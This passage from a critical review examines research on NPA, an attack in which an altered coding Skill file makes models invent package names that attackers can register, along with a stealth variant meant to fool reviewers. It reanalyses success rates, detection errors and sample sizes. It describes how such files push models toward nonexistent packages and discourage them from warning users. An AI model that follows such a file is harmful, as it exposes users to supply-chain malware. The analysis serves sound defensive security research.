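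Nearly all of these requests also contained a false premise, so the experiment shows at most that tone affects how readily a model accepts it. The solvable controls used the same frames and test the claim about neutral wording more directly. But models hallucinated only 70 times on the controls, or about seven times per frame, which is too few to detect any but a very large effect.

### The same task in different words

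Two other experiments gave models the same tasks under every wording, which avoids the main weakness of the framing comparison. Neither planted a false name, but they also did not count missing packages.

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, took eight ways of phrasing a request from research on workplace persuasion. One version flatters the model, another appeals to friendship, and two use threats. A ninth, neutral version just asks for a solution. They gave five open-weight models 1,055 competition-style programming problems and 485 problems from real software projects in all nine wordings, and collected about 180,000 answers.

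Wording that applied pressure was associated with less correct and less secure code. Deaconu and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because certain phrasings occur alongside certain kinds of answer in the training data, not because of anything like stress. Commands, for instance, may tend to precede short replies that stick to the task. The comparison is confounded by prompt length, since the neutral version is a single sentence and the others add several. Testing a long but irrelevant preamble would show whether some of the effect comes from the extra text.

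They also report that some wordings increased hallucination, but this finding comes from a much smaller part of the study. Two researchers, who did not know which wording had produced which answer, described 350 answers by hand, or about 39 per wording. These answers were drawn from those with the highest and lowest scores on measures such as correctness and security, so the sample is not typical. The hallucination category also included reasoning that gets stuck. Competition problems rarely need an outside package, so we can learn little from this result about invented package names.

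A Skill usually contains many instructions at once, and Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested whether ordinary instructions have a different effect in combination. They varied three things: the output format (free text, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme). This gives 27 combinations, which they applied to the same 164 Python problems on five OpenAI models. They measured the share of problems solved and calculated

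I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_f + Δ_p + Δ_u)

Here Y is the share of problems solved with all three instructions, Y₀ is the share solved with none, and each Δ is the change when one instruction (format, persona or urgency) appears alone. I is zero if the three effects add up. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of the problems, the format alone lowers that by 2 points, and the persona and urgency alone change nothing. The expected share for the combination is then 78%. If the model solves 70% with all three, I is −8 points.

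For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining prompt features typically lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than their separate effects predicted. The largest loss, 12.2 points or 20 problems, came when a prompt to GPT-4o-mini combined a request for JSON, expert framing and moderate urgency. Because this was the most extreme of 40 such results, a repeat test would probably find a smaller loss. The newer GPT-4.1 models were less affected, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to use a structured format.

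Combinations with JSON did much more harm than those with XML, which suggests that the format matters more than the tone. Still, instructions that are harmless separately can do damage together, so someone who reviews a Skill one line at a time can miss the problem. These tests don't show whether such combinations can also lead to more invented packages, because each problem requires a single function and the score depends only on whether it works.

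Krishna and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of ordinary wording. They combined seven phrasings with 13 tasks and repeated each combination five times, for 455 requests per model in each programming language. They then counted the responses that included at least one nonexistent package. The phrasings include a plain request for code, a how-to question and a request for five suitable libraries. The last changes the scope, since it asks for several names in one answer.

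Hallucination rates ranged from 0.22% for one model in JavaScript to 46.15% for another in Python. The abstract lists task specificity among the factors that affect the rate, but the analysis in the text gives rates by language and model, not by task or phrasing. The tasks also differ in how obscure they are. They range from fast XML parsing to configuring one particular network card, and a request about an old piece of hardware is both more specific and more obscure. A model might invent a package for it because few real ones exist, however the developer words the request.

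## Optimised instruction files and how harmless their wording is

Experiments on ordinary wording found effects that were small or that a false name in the prompt could explain. Hsu and colleagues report much larger effects for NPA. However, an automated search for text that makes a model invent packages may not produce wording that looks harmless, so the size of the effect and the neutrality of the text need separate checks.

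### A published style guide as the control

Hsu and colleagues started from a widely used Skill, a Python style guide from the online marketplace SkillsMP. It covers habits such as readable code, type hints and error handling, with short examples of good and bad code. A public listing, skills.sh's *python-patterns* (2026), shows 8,200 installs. The guide mentions some real packages, such as the code formatter Black and the testing tool pytest, but contains no advice to use more packages or newer ones. The baseline is the rate at which models invent packages under this guide. The comparison has no condition without a Skill, so it can't show whether the guide itself changes that rate.

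The four main target models have open weights. Two are coding models from the same family, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The others are Gemma 3 12B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B.

The coding requests come from the benchmark that Spracklen and colleagues published. According to *PackMonitor*, the benchmark contains about 40,000 tasks, around half of them in Python. The Python tasks form four sets, two of Stack Overflow questions and two of model-written tasks about popular packages. Each pair has an older set, based on long-standing popularity, and a recent one.

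For each set of requests, the search compared altered versions of the style guide on 5% of the prompts, and the researchers tested the winning Skill on the other 95%. If the four sets are about equal in size, each had roughly 250 prompts for the search and 4,750 for the test. Without this separation, the search could have found a Skill that happened to suit the test prompts, which would have made the reported rates too high.

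The search scored invented packages and nothing else, so mild wording had no advantage over blunt wording. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be unnatural or aggressive enough to make a human reviewer suspicious. They therefore created NPA-Stealth, a variant meant to look fully harmless. They define it as the rewritten Skill S′ that maximises

Hallucination(S′) − λ₁ × Suspicion(S′) − λ₂ × UtilityLoss(S′, S)

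Hallucination(S′) is the rate of invented packages under the rewritten Skill, Suspicion(S′) is how easily a scanner or a person would notice something wrong with it, and UtilityLoss(S′, S) is how far it departs from the purpose of the original Skill S. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much suspicion and utility loss matter. A high λ₁ gives a Skill that few reviewers would question, even if it produces fewer invented packages. In practice the researchers asked a language model to rewrite the style guide, so the formula describes their goal more than how they produced the rewrite.

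### Large effects on some models and almost none on others

The table shows hallucination success rates, first under the ordinary Skill and then under NPA.

| Model | Package tasks, older | Package tasks, recent | Stack Overflow, older | Stack Overflow, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5.21% → 12.32% | 5.84% → 25.90% | 7.36% → 8.89% | 14.77% → 15.32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.53% → 57.76% | 4.54% → 78.99% | 4.68% → 37.98% | 9.48% → 23.70% |
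| Gemma 3 12B | 8.85% → 27.27% | 9.82% → 16.76% | 8.98% → 45.74% | 14.95% → 57.79% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 37.22% → 51.42% | 35.58% → 56.98% | 44.80% → 71.99% | 50.20% → 54.29% |

The rate rose in all 16 cases, by 23.6 percentage points on average. Hsu and colleagues' main examples are the two package-task results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which are the two largest increases in the table. The smallest increase was about half a point, for the 14B model on recent Stack Overflow questions. Chance would often produce a difference that small, even with several thousand prompts.

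NPA raised the hallucination rate of the larger Qwen model by 44 points on average and that of the smaller one by 7, although the larger model invented fewer packages under the ordinary Skill. This is easier to explain if the Skill is in effect a request for unusual packages and the larger model is better at following Skills. If the attack worked by exposing gaps in what a model knows about packages, the smaller model would probably be affected at least as much.

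Nemotron already invented a package in more than a third of its responses under the ordinary Skill, so its rate had less room to rise. That explains only part of the difference. If NPA never removes an invented package from a response, then on the older package tasks it introduced one into 56% of the 32B model's clean responses, compared with 23% of Nemotron's.

The researchers report only one search for each of the table's 16 cells, and each search produced a different Skill. A low figure may therefore mean that the model resists the attack, or only that the search found a poor Skill. The two models with the largest average increases also differed in where their rates rose most, which was on package tasks for the 32B model and on Stack Overflow questions for Gemma. Repeating each search several times would show how much of this is luck, whereas adding more test prompts would not.

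### The same Skill on other models

An attacker who publishes a Skill usually does not know which model will load it. Hsu and colleagues therefore took a Skill produced by a search on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and tested it on other models, including two not used in any search. GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 1.28% to 29.29%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 16.43% to 17.74%.

Both models received the same text, so differences between Skills cannot explain this gap. GPT-5 rarely invented packages under the ordinary Skill, so it is unlikely to have lacked the knowledge to name real ones. It is also much better than the other model at following detailed instructions. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result matches the difference between the two Qwen models. Developers can't assume that a stronger model will protect them from a bad Skill just because its baseline hallucination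 rate is low.

The researchers also exchanged Skills among the four main models. For Gemma and Nemotron, all six results with a borrowed Skill were above the baseline, though often not by much:

| Source of the Skill | Rate for Gemma 3 12B | Rate for Nemotron 3 Nano 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Skill | 8.85% | 37.22% |
| Search on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.79% | 41.50% |
| Search on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17.53% | 47.01% |
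| Search on the other model in this table | 10.62% | 41.49% |
| Search on the model itself | 27.27% | 51.42% |

For Gemma, a borrowed Skill produced between 5% and 47% of the increase that its own Skill produced. For Nemotron, the range was 30% to 69%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers between models. The rate does usually rise, but an attacker could not predict by how much. Their comparison also seems to mix two sets of tasks, since the rate listed for the 14B model under its own Skill is for recent package tasks, while the other models' rates are for older ones. This makes borrowed Skills look worse on the 14B model than they would if the tasks matched.

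### Creative wording, blunt and mild

To find out which instructions cause the increase, the researchers sorted them into types and tested each type alone on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Some instructions ask the model to be creative, others to be exhaustive or to look for further possibilities. The researchers ran the test once with wording in the style of NPA and once under the stealth constraint, which requires the text to look harmless.

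| Instructions in the Skill | In the style of NPA | Under the stealth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None added (ordinary Skill) | 3.53% | 3.53% |
| Exhaustiveness | 3.57% | 3.65% |
| Looking for possibilities | 17.21% | 3.91% |
| Creativity | 44.60% | 3.68% |
| Creativity and exhaustiveness | 55.96% | 3.85% |
| Full attack | 57.76% | 8.26% |

In the NPA style, creativity does most of the work. Exhaustiveness does nothing alone but seems to add to the effect of creativity. Jadhav and colleagues' formula for combined instructions gives the size of that addition. Creativity alone adds 41.07 points to the baseline and exhaustiveness alone adds 0.04, so

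I = 55.96 − (3.53 + 41.07 + 0.04) = 11.32 points

An instruction to leave nothing out may matter only after another instruction has turned the model towards unusual packages. But 11 points may be within the normal variation between Skills. When Hsu and colleagues put the NPA text in three different places in the Skill, the rate ranged from 46.75% to 62.92%, a spread of 16 points.

The right-hand column matters more for the claim about harmless wording. Under the stealth constraint, the same types of instruction raised the rate by 0.12 to 0.38 points. With about 4,750 test prompts, the largest increase amounts to 18 extra responses, which could easily be chance. An instruction to be creative produced a rate of 44.60% in its blunt version and 3.68% in its mild version. The increase must therefore come from something that only the blunt version contains, which the word "creativity" does not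 identify.

Hsu and colleagues similarly found, while designing NPA-Stealth, that adding neutral sentences about imagination or completeness to the end of a Skill had only a limited effect. Yet in their abstract, their example of a benign instruction that makes models invent packages is encouragement to be imaginative and exhaustive. Their test supports that claim for blunt wording but offers almost no support for it for mild wording.

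The full NPA-Stealth Skill reached 8.26%, more than double the baseline and far more than chance would explain with this number of prompts. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from the overall framing of the rewritten text, since no single type of instruction could produce it. They may be right, but the full version may also have contained requests that the separate versions did not, and the example printed in the paper gives some reason to think so.

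### What the printed examples contain

Hsu and colleagues reproduce an ordinary Skill, an NPA Skill and an NPA-Stealth Skill in an appendix and describe them as representative of the instructions in their experiments. The wording of the two altered files is hard to call neutral.

The NPA file has a heading about forcing fake packages. It also requires experimental packages in place of Python's standard library, partly in lines formatted to resemble commands from the system, and some of its code examples import packages that appear to be invented. A developer who likes new tools could sincerely write a preference for experimental packages into a Skill, but a heading about fake packages has no such innocent explanation. Anyone who read the file beforehand would have good reason not to install it.

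The NPA-Stealth file is more surprising because it is meant to avoid suspicion, yet its short description openly states the aim of increasing the use of packages that do not exist. An agent normally loads that description at startup, and it is also the part a person is most likely to read when choosing a Skill. A section near the top explains the aim at greater length. Later sections present about 30 made-up packages with install commands, and the file discourages the model from warning that a package may not exist.

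The request that is supposed to have produced this file is much milder than the file itself. As printed in the appendix, it asks a language model to make the style guide encourage more creativity and a wider search for solutions, so that the final answer is correct and effective. It does not mention packages. In the main text, however, the researchers describe a request that also aims for more plausible but unverified packages. A mild request could lead a language model to write something blunter than intended, but it would be odd for the model to add a research aim that nobody had mentioned. The simplest explanation is that a different request, or a longer exchange, produced the printed file.

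The hallucination rates give another reason to doubt that this file produced the reported results. A Skill that openly encourages invented packages and supplies 30 examples might be expected to work at least as well as NPA, but on the same model and prompts the rate was 8.26% for NPA-Stealth and 57.76% for NPA. The file limits its instructions to a research setting, and a model that follows this limit closely might not apply them during an ordinary coding task. That could explain the low rate, but it would also mean that the file is weak because its text is so explicit about when to apply it.

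In their ethics statement, Hsu and colleagues say they avoid revealing complete fake package names, but both altered files contain names that look complete. They may have changed the names or other parts of the text before publication. If so, a reader can't use the appendix to judge exactly what the models or the reviewers saw. They could settle the question by publishing a fingerprint of each tested file, which would let an approved researcher confirm a match without making the text public.

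### Copied names

The invented names in these files also complicate the measurement. Suppose a Skill contains an example that imports a nonexistent package, and the model repeats that import in its answer. The response counts as a hallucination, but the model has only copied a name the attacker supplied. In Krishna and colleagues' terms, this is an induced hallucination, like those caused by planted names in the experiments on ordinary wording.

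Hsu and colleagues report removing Python's standard-library modules before counting invented packages, but they don't mention removing names already printed in the Skill. Unless they did so without reporting it, names the model copied from a Skill counted towards that Skill's success rate.

Models are likely to copy package names from instruction files. Wang and colleagues found that coding agents will import a package because a rule file names it. The security company Aikido describes a real case in which Skill files spread a command for an npm package that did not exist. An agent that follows such a file runs the command without first checking the package. If someone has since registered the name, the tool that runs the command can offer to install the package.

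Copying cannot explain all of the NPA results. The researchers counted 2,707 different names under NPA, far more than the printed file contains. If the earlier estimate of nearly 5,000 inventions in total is right, fewer than half would be copies even if every repeated name came from the Skill. This limit applies to names, not responses, so it does not show how much of the 57.76% would remain if copies were excluded.

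A model can also imitate examples without repeating them. After reading several invented names built on the same pattern, it may apply the pattern to its own task and produce a new name. Removing the printed names from the count would not remove these new ones. A better test would compare three Skills with the same instructions, one with invented examples, one with real packages as examples and one with no examples. If the hallucination rate fell sharply in the second and third, the invented examples would be responsible for much of the effect. If it stayed near 57.76%, the instructions alone would be enough to produce the effect.

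The ordinary style guide also contains placeholder imports, such as those for a made-up project in a lesson on arranging files. If a model copies these and they are missing from PyPI, they raise the baseline rate and make the increase under NPA look slightly smaller than it is. The effect is probably minor because the guide has few such placeholders.

Copying affects the threat as well as the statistics. Hsu and colleagues say that NPA differs from attacks that steer a model to a chosen name mainly because it has no target package. If models mostly repeated the names in the Skill, the attacker would know in advance which names to register, and the attack would in practice be targeted. Reviewing would also be easier, because reviewers could look up every package the Skill mentions.

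### The case for calling the attack neutral

The researchers' argument has some force, because the Skill doesn't need to contain instructions to steal data, damage files or conceal the model's actions from the user's employer. A reviewer who looks only for such instructions could find none and approve the Skill.

Ten students also rated the files for suspicion on a seven-point scale, giving NPA-Stealth an average of 1.2 and NPA an average of 5.0. If the scale starts at 1 and each student gave one score, at least eight of the ten gave NPA-Stealth the lowest possible score. The gap of 3.8 points is too wide to attribute to the small sample.

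Despite NPA's name, the students gave its Skill a rating of 5.0, which is in the suspicious half of the scale. This is the attack that produced the 57.76% and 78.99% results. The students' judgement agrees with the researchers' remark that the search can produce aggressive wording. NPA can be neutral in the sense that it specifies no target and still look wrong to most people who read it.

The score for NPA-Stealth is harder to interpret because Hsu and colleagues do not identify the file that the students rated. It seems unlikely that eight or more students read the printed file, which states its aim of increasing nonexistent packages, and found nothing suspicious. They may have skimmed a long document or taken suspicion to mean malicious code, which the file does not contain. In either case, the rating would be weak evidence that the wording is harmless.

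If the reviewers rated a different, milder file, the score of 1.2 could be accurate, but we would need to know whether that same file produced the 8.26% rate. Finding that one Skill looks harmless and another raises hallucinations does not demonstrate an attack that does both. Researchers could easily test this by giving the same set of files, ranging from mild to blunt, to both the models and the reviewers, then plotting each file's hallucination rate against its suspicion score. Professional developers would be better reviewers than students, since they decide which Skills a company installs.

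### Effect size and harmlessness

Even without that experiment, the results follow a clear order. Text that changes only the style has no visible effect, as Wang and colleagues' near-zero result for their Illusionist method shows. Mild instructions to be creative or exhaustive raise the 32B model's hallucination rate by less than half a point. On the same prompts, NPA-Stealth raises it by about 5 points, and NPA, which the students found suspicious, raises it by 54 points.

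The other models show the same difference between the two attacks. These are averages over the four sets of requests:

| Model | Ordinary Skill | NPA-Stealth | NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.3% | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.6% | 11.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 42.0% | 42.9% | 58.7% |

Across all 16 cases, NPA-Stealth raised the hallucination rate by 2.8 points on average, about an eighth of the increase under NPA. The rate fell in two cases. The largest increase was 7.7 points, for the 32B model on recent Stack Overflow questions.

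Two other measurements make NPA-Stealth look stronger. Its install success rate on the older package tasks was 23.14% for the 32B model. However, that is higher than the share of responses with any invented package, which should be impossible under the definitions. In separate tests with three coding agents, its hallucination rates were between 29% and 36%. Neither result comes with a suspicion rating for an identified file, so neither helps show how harmless the wording is.

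A small increase can still matter if enough people use the Skill. If each of the 8,200 installs of the original style guide handled one coding request a day, a rise from 3.53% to 8.26% would mean about 390 more responses a day with an invented package. The attacker would have to make the altered copy as popular as the original and also register the right package names. For a single developer using the 32B model, the same rise would mean about one extra response with an invented package in every 21 requests.

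## What attack success rates count

To get the 57.76% figure for NPA, a program finds the package names in each response, discards the modules that come with Python, looks up the rest in a registry, and counts the responses with at least one name missing from it. Each step can introduce errors, some of which may be larger when the model has loaded an attacker's Skill rather than an ordinary one.

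Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing attack success rates is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the measurements are accurate. Their examples are jailbreaks, but studies of packages that code models invent can also fail both conditions.

### Finding the package names

Raj and Sahu built a tool that checks a model's code for suspicious packages and asks the model to try again if it finds any. The first version searched the whole response, so it picked up words from English sentences, such as "github", and abbreviations that programmers use for packages in their code, such as "np". When a tester typed a sentence asking to install "requests, flask and pandas", the tool flagged "and" as an invented package.

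With that version, 79% of prompts (55 of 70) still had a flagged name after the retry. The figure fell to 57% (33 of 58) once the tool read only code blocks and parsed import lines properly, and to 30% (18 of 60) after Raj and Sahu added a table of packages whose import and install names differ. The three sets of prompts overlapped but were not identical, and the last version also used newer software for the classifier, so the effect of each fix is uncertain. Still, more than half of the original rate seems to have come from the tool's mistakes.

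Spracklen and colleagues avoided much of this parsing by asking the model which packages its code needed. But they told the model to begin its reply with a package name unless there was no code to examine. A model whose code used only Python's standard library therefore had no correct way to answer, and the instruction may have prompted some guesses.

Models can rank differently depending on where the package names come from. The table compares Spracklen and colleagues' Python hallucination rates for all package names with those for names in install commands.

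| Model | All names | Names in install commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% of 76,313 | 3.77% of 1,381 |
| DeepSeek 1B | 13.63% of 91,543 | 26.85% of 2,730 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.12% of 106,487 | 16.15% of 1,127 |
| CodeLlama 34B Python | 20.97% of 57,833 | 3.87% of 181 |

DeepSeek 1B has a lower hallucination rate than CodeLlama 34B Python across all names, but a rate seven times as high in install commands. The install-command sample is small, at 181 names.

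Hsu and colleagues say they followed the same benchmark's evaluation settings, but they do not specify whether they asked the model follow-up questions. If they did, a response could count as a success even if the invented package's name appeared only in the follow-up answer and not in the code.

### Removing the standard library

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting standard-library modules such as "json" as missing packages added 7.6 percentage points to the average Python hallucination rate. This mistake can also distort comparisons between methods, because it added 9.4 points when the models revised their own answers but only 2.8 when they first received a list of real packages. Revising gave a slightly lower rate than always choosing the most likely token (19.0% against 19.3%), but the mistake made it look worse (28.4%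 against 27.4%).

These modules can reasonably be counted as valid packages or left out. The same study counts them, which gives a rate of 24.7%. Hsu and colleagues leave them out. Doing that in the first study would raise its rate to at least 26.7%, because the total would fall while the number of invented names stayed the same.

### Looking up the rest

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* distinguishes the package a developer installs from the one the code imports. The two can have different names, as with "pillow" and "PIL". Spracklen and colleagues add that nobody reserves module names, so two unrelated packages can provide modules with the same name. An import line therefore does not always identify a package.

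If nobody has registered the import name on PyPI, a simple lookup counts correct code as a hallucination. If someone else has registered it, the lookup finds the wrong package. Raj and Sahu's tool tries to catch the second case by checking packages for signs of real maintenance, such as a link to source code. It raised 90 flags for names that exist on PyPI, but at least 54 of those were for the correct import names of well-known projects, including 36 for "pil". Those flags were mistakes for import lines, but in an install command the same names would fetch something other than the intended package. Counting both kinds of line together therefore mixes harmless imports with risky installations.

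The date of the registry copy also matters. The open-source tool garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, compares package names with a stored list, and its current settings for Python use one from October 2024. Its documentation warns that the tool will report a real package as invented if the model learned about it but it is newer than the list, and will accept an invented name as real if somebody registered it before the list was made. Because of the second error, the measured hallucination rate falls as attackers register more of the names that models invent.

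Krishna and colleagues collected release dates along with package names, so they could reconstruct what a registry contained on any day. Hsu and colleagues give no date for their check. If they used an old list, it would probably exaggerate the effect of NPA, because a Skill that asks for experimental packages should lead a model to name more recent ones, and the list would count real packages published after it was made as invented. The error is unlikely to be large, because Hsu and colleagues also report that 99.79% of the invented names under NPA were available to register.

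Checking online whether a package exists avoids relying on an outdated list, but the result depends on the network. Packages for the programming language Go have web-style addresses, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counts a package as invented if the address in an install command is unreachable. A real package would therefore count as a hallucination if its address were private or temporarily down.

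### Per package, per response or per install command

Even when a study correctly identifies every invented package name, its hallucination rate can vary widely depending on what it counts. Suppose a model gives ten answers. One lists 20 packages, 15 of them invented, and each of the other nine lists two real packages and an install command for them. The rate per package is 15 out of 38, or 39%. The rate per response is 10%, because only one answer contains an invented package. The rate per install command is zero, because none of the commands includes an invented package.

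All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per package measures how reliable the model's package names are. The rate per response is closer to what a user experiences, and the rate per install command measures how often a command would fail or fetch an attacker's code. Spracklen and colleagues' average for open models, 21.7% of packages, is therefore not comparable with NPA's 57.76% of responses.

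A rate per response also depends on how many packages each answer names. If each name has probability p of being invented, independently of the others, an answer with n names contains at least one invention with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that any one name is invented, is 2%, an answer with two names has a 4.0% chance of containing an invention, and one with ten names has an 18.3% chance. Answers can differ this much in length. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, models asked to recommend packages averaged between about one and twelve names per answer.

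Chouldechova and colleagues found that the same arithmetic affected a comparison of two jailbreaks, with repeated attempts in place of repeated names. One method had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first could choose the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

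The formula also gives a rough test of NPA. If the attack left the accuracy of each name unchanged and only made answers longer, the required increase in length would be

n(attack) / n(ordinary) = ln(1 − attack rate) / ln(1 − baseline rate)

The table applies this to results on the older package tasks.

| Model and attack | Hallucination success rate | Packages needed per answer, compared with the ordinary Skill |
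|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, NPA | 3.53% → 57.76% | 24 times as many |
| Gemma 3 12B, NPA | 8.85% → 27.27% | 3.4 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, NPA | 5.21% → 12.32% | 2.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, NPA-Stealth | 3.53% → 8.26% | 2.4 times |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, NPA | 37.22% → 51.42% | 1.6 times |

Longer lists can't plausibly explain the first result, because an answer that normally names two packages would have to name 48. But they could explain the whole increase under NPA-Stealth, where going from two packages to five would be enough. In that case, a user would still get more invented packages per answer, but the attack would not have made each named package more likely to be invented.

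These multiples are approximate because names in the same answer are not independent. Some requests are much harder than others, so extra invented names will often appear in answers that already contain one, and the lists would have to grow even more. But a model asked for more packages may run out of ones it knows and become less accurate. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that drew on a wider range of packages also had higher hallucination rates per package, though they compared different models, not short and long answers from the same model.

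We have particular reason to suspect longer lists in NPA, because the score that guided Hsu and colleagues' search depended mainly on the number of different invented names and much less on the share of names that were invented. A Skill that produced ten invented names among a hundred would have scored well above one that produced five names, all invented. The search may therefore have favoured Skills that made the model list more packages. Without the number of packages per answer, we can't separate this effect from a loss of accuracy.

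Responses that name no package lower the share of responses with an invented package. Churilov found invented packages in 2% to 3% of responses, while 4% to 5% of the package names were invented. The share of responses could not have been lower than the share of names if every response had named at least one package and the invented names had been spread evenly.

### An install rate above the hallucination rate

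Hsu and colleagues define both success rates as shares of the evaluated responses, so the install rate should never exceed the hallucination rate. But for Gemma under NPA-Stealth, on recent package tasks, the hallucination success rate is 11.26% and the install success rate is 66.49%. The install rate is higher in 26 of the 64 pairs of rates in the paper's main results, including 12 of the 16 for NPA-Stealth.

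The most likely explanation is that the two rates have different denominators. Suppose Gemma gives 1,000 responses, of which 113 contain an invented package and 100 contain an install command. If 66 of those commands name an invented package, the install rate is 66% of the responses with a command but 6.6% of all responses, which would be consistent with the 11.3% hallucination rate. If so, at most 17% of Gemma's responses contained an install command, since a larger share would imply more invented packages than the hallucination rate allows. That is plausible, given that install commands appeared in only 7% of the outputs in Spracklen and colleagues' study.

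Some of the other install rates also look like fractions with small denominators. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, they include 7.14%, 3.57% and 25.93%, which match 1/14, 1/28 and 7/27. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but if 25.93% does mean 7 commands out of 27, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 45%.

Alternatively, the researchers may have taken names for the hallucination rate from import lines only. A response could then import real modules and still tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist, which would raise only the install rate. If the install rate is a share of all responses, two-thirds of Gemma's answers contained a command that an attacker could exploit. If it is a share of only the responses with install commands, the proportion of all answers might be closer to one in fifteen. Publishing the number of responses behind each percentage would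 settle the question.

Dividing only by the number of responses with install commands causes a further problem, because a Skill can change how often the model writes such commands. Suppose that with an ordinary Skill, 50 of 1,000 responses contain an install command, and 5 of those name a missing package. With an altered Skill, 400 of 1,000 contain one, and 20 of those name a missing package. The install rate falls from 10% to 5%, but users see four times as many dangerous commands.

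### Subtracting the baseline

On the older package tasks, NPA raised Nemotron's hallucination rate by 14.2 percentage points, from 37.22% to 51.42%. If NPA never prevented a hallucination that would otherwise have occurred, about 72% of the hallucinations counted as its successes would have happened without it. The share is only 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose rate rose by 54.2 points to 57.76%.

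NPA raised Gemma's rate from 8.85% to 27.27%, an increase of 18.4 points, which is larger than the increase for Nemotron. Without subtracting the starting rates, we would instead conclude that NPA works much better on Nemotron.

Jailbreak studies have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which 31% to 52% of the supposedly harmful prompts succeeded without any alteration. Many of those prompts were reasonable questions that a model had no need to refuse.

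Subtraction also removes part of the error from a faulty detector. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate in a form equivalent to

measured rate = s × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of successes, s is the share of true successes that the detector counts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If s and f are the same with and without the attack, the measured increase is the true increase multiplied by (s − f).

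Suppose an attack raises the true hallucination rate from 1% to 10%, and the detector catches every hallucination but also flags 3% of clean responses, perhaps because of mismatched import names. The measured rates are then 4.0% and 12.7%. The measured increase is 8.7 points, close to the true 9, but the ratio drops from 10 to about 3. Detector errors therefore affect claims about how many times an attack multiplies the hallucination rate much more than claims about percentage points.

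This works only if the detector makes the same errors under both Skills. A stale registry copy would break that condition, for the reason already given. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50%, scored by an automatic judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one system and wrongly counts more failures as successes on the other. To rule out such a difference, researchers would need to hand-check a sample of flagged and unflagged responses under each Skill.

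### How many responses, and how many searches

Small increases need large experiments. The standard aim is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses needed under each Skill is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

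Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. The table applies the formula to some of Hsu and colleagues' results.

| Rates to distinguish | Result | Responses needed under each Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 3.53% and 8.26% | NPA-Stealth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 385 |
| 5.21% and 5.91% | NPA-Stealth, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | about 17,000 |
| 3.53% and 3.85% | Mild creative and exhaustive wording, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 54,000 |
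| 14.77% and 15.32% | NPA on recent Stack Overflow questions, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | about 66,000 |

Each set has roughly 4,500 to 4,800 test prompts, which is more than enough for the first comparison but far too few for the other three. With a baseline of 3.53%, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only increases of a little over one percentage point or more. The near-zero results for mild wording could therefore reflect either no effect or a small one, but they rule out an increase close to the 41 points from blunt requests for creativity.

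The formula assumes separate prompts for each Skill, but Hsu and colleagues used the same ones for both. Comparing the two responses to each prompt would need fewer prompts, because those with the same outcome under both Skills add no noise. If the outcome changed for 2% of prompts, about 15,000 prompts would be enough to detect the difference between 3.53% and 3.85%. This analysis needs results for individual prompts, which the paper's percentages do not provide.

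Hsu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not state how many responses each rate is based on. This matters little for the hallucination rates, because readers can estimate the sample size from the benchmark. With about 4,600 responses, the 95% interval around 8.26% extends about 0.8 percentage points each way. The omission matters more for the install rates, because their denominators are unknown and may be tiny.

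Those intervals would not account for how much results vary from one search to another. Suppose repeated searches produced Skills whose hallucination rates had a standard deviation of 8 points. The result of one search would then usually fall within 16 points of the average, and the mean of five searches would usually fall within about 7 points of it.

How much the rate varies with changes to the instructions is unknown, and sampling the same model again is a poor way to estimate it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports a standard deviation of only 0.67 points in Python rates across three repeated runs, but the instructions were the same each time. Moving the NPA text within a Skill shifted the rate by up to 16 points. Variation of that size would almost certainly not erase a difference of 50 points, but it might erase a difference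 of 10 points between two models.

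## Comparison with jailbreaks and prompt injection

Researchers report an "attack success rate" for jailbreaks, prompt injection and NPA, but they count different things as success. The three kinds of attack also have different aims and victims, so these percentages are a poor basis for ranking them.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Harmful content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce | An output or action that serves the attacker, such as installing a chosen package | More invented package names, some of which the attacker can register |
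| What the text asks for | Something forbidden, often in disguise | Something the user did not ask for | Qualities such as creativity or completeness |
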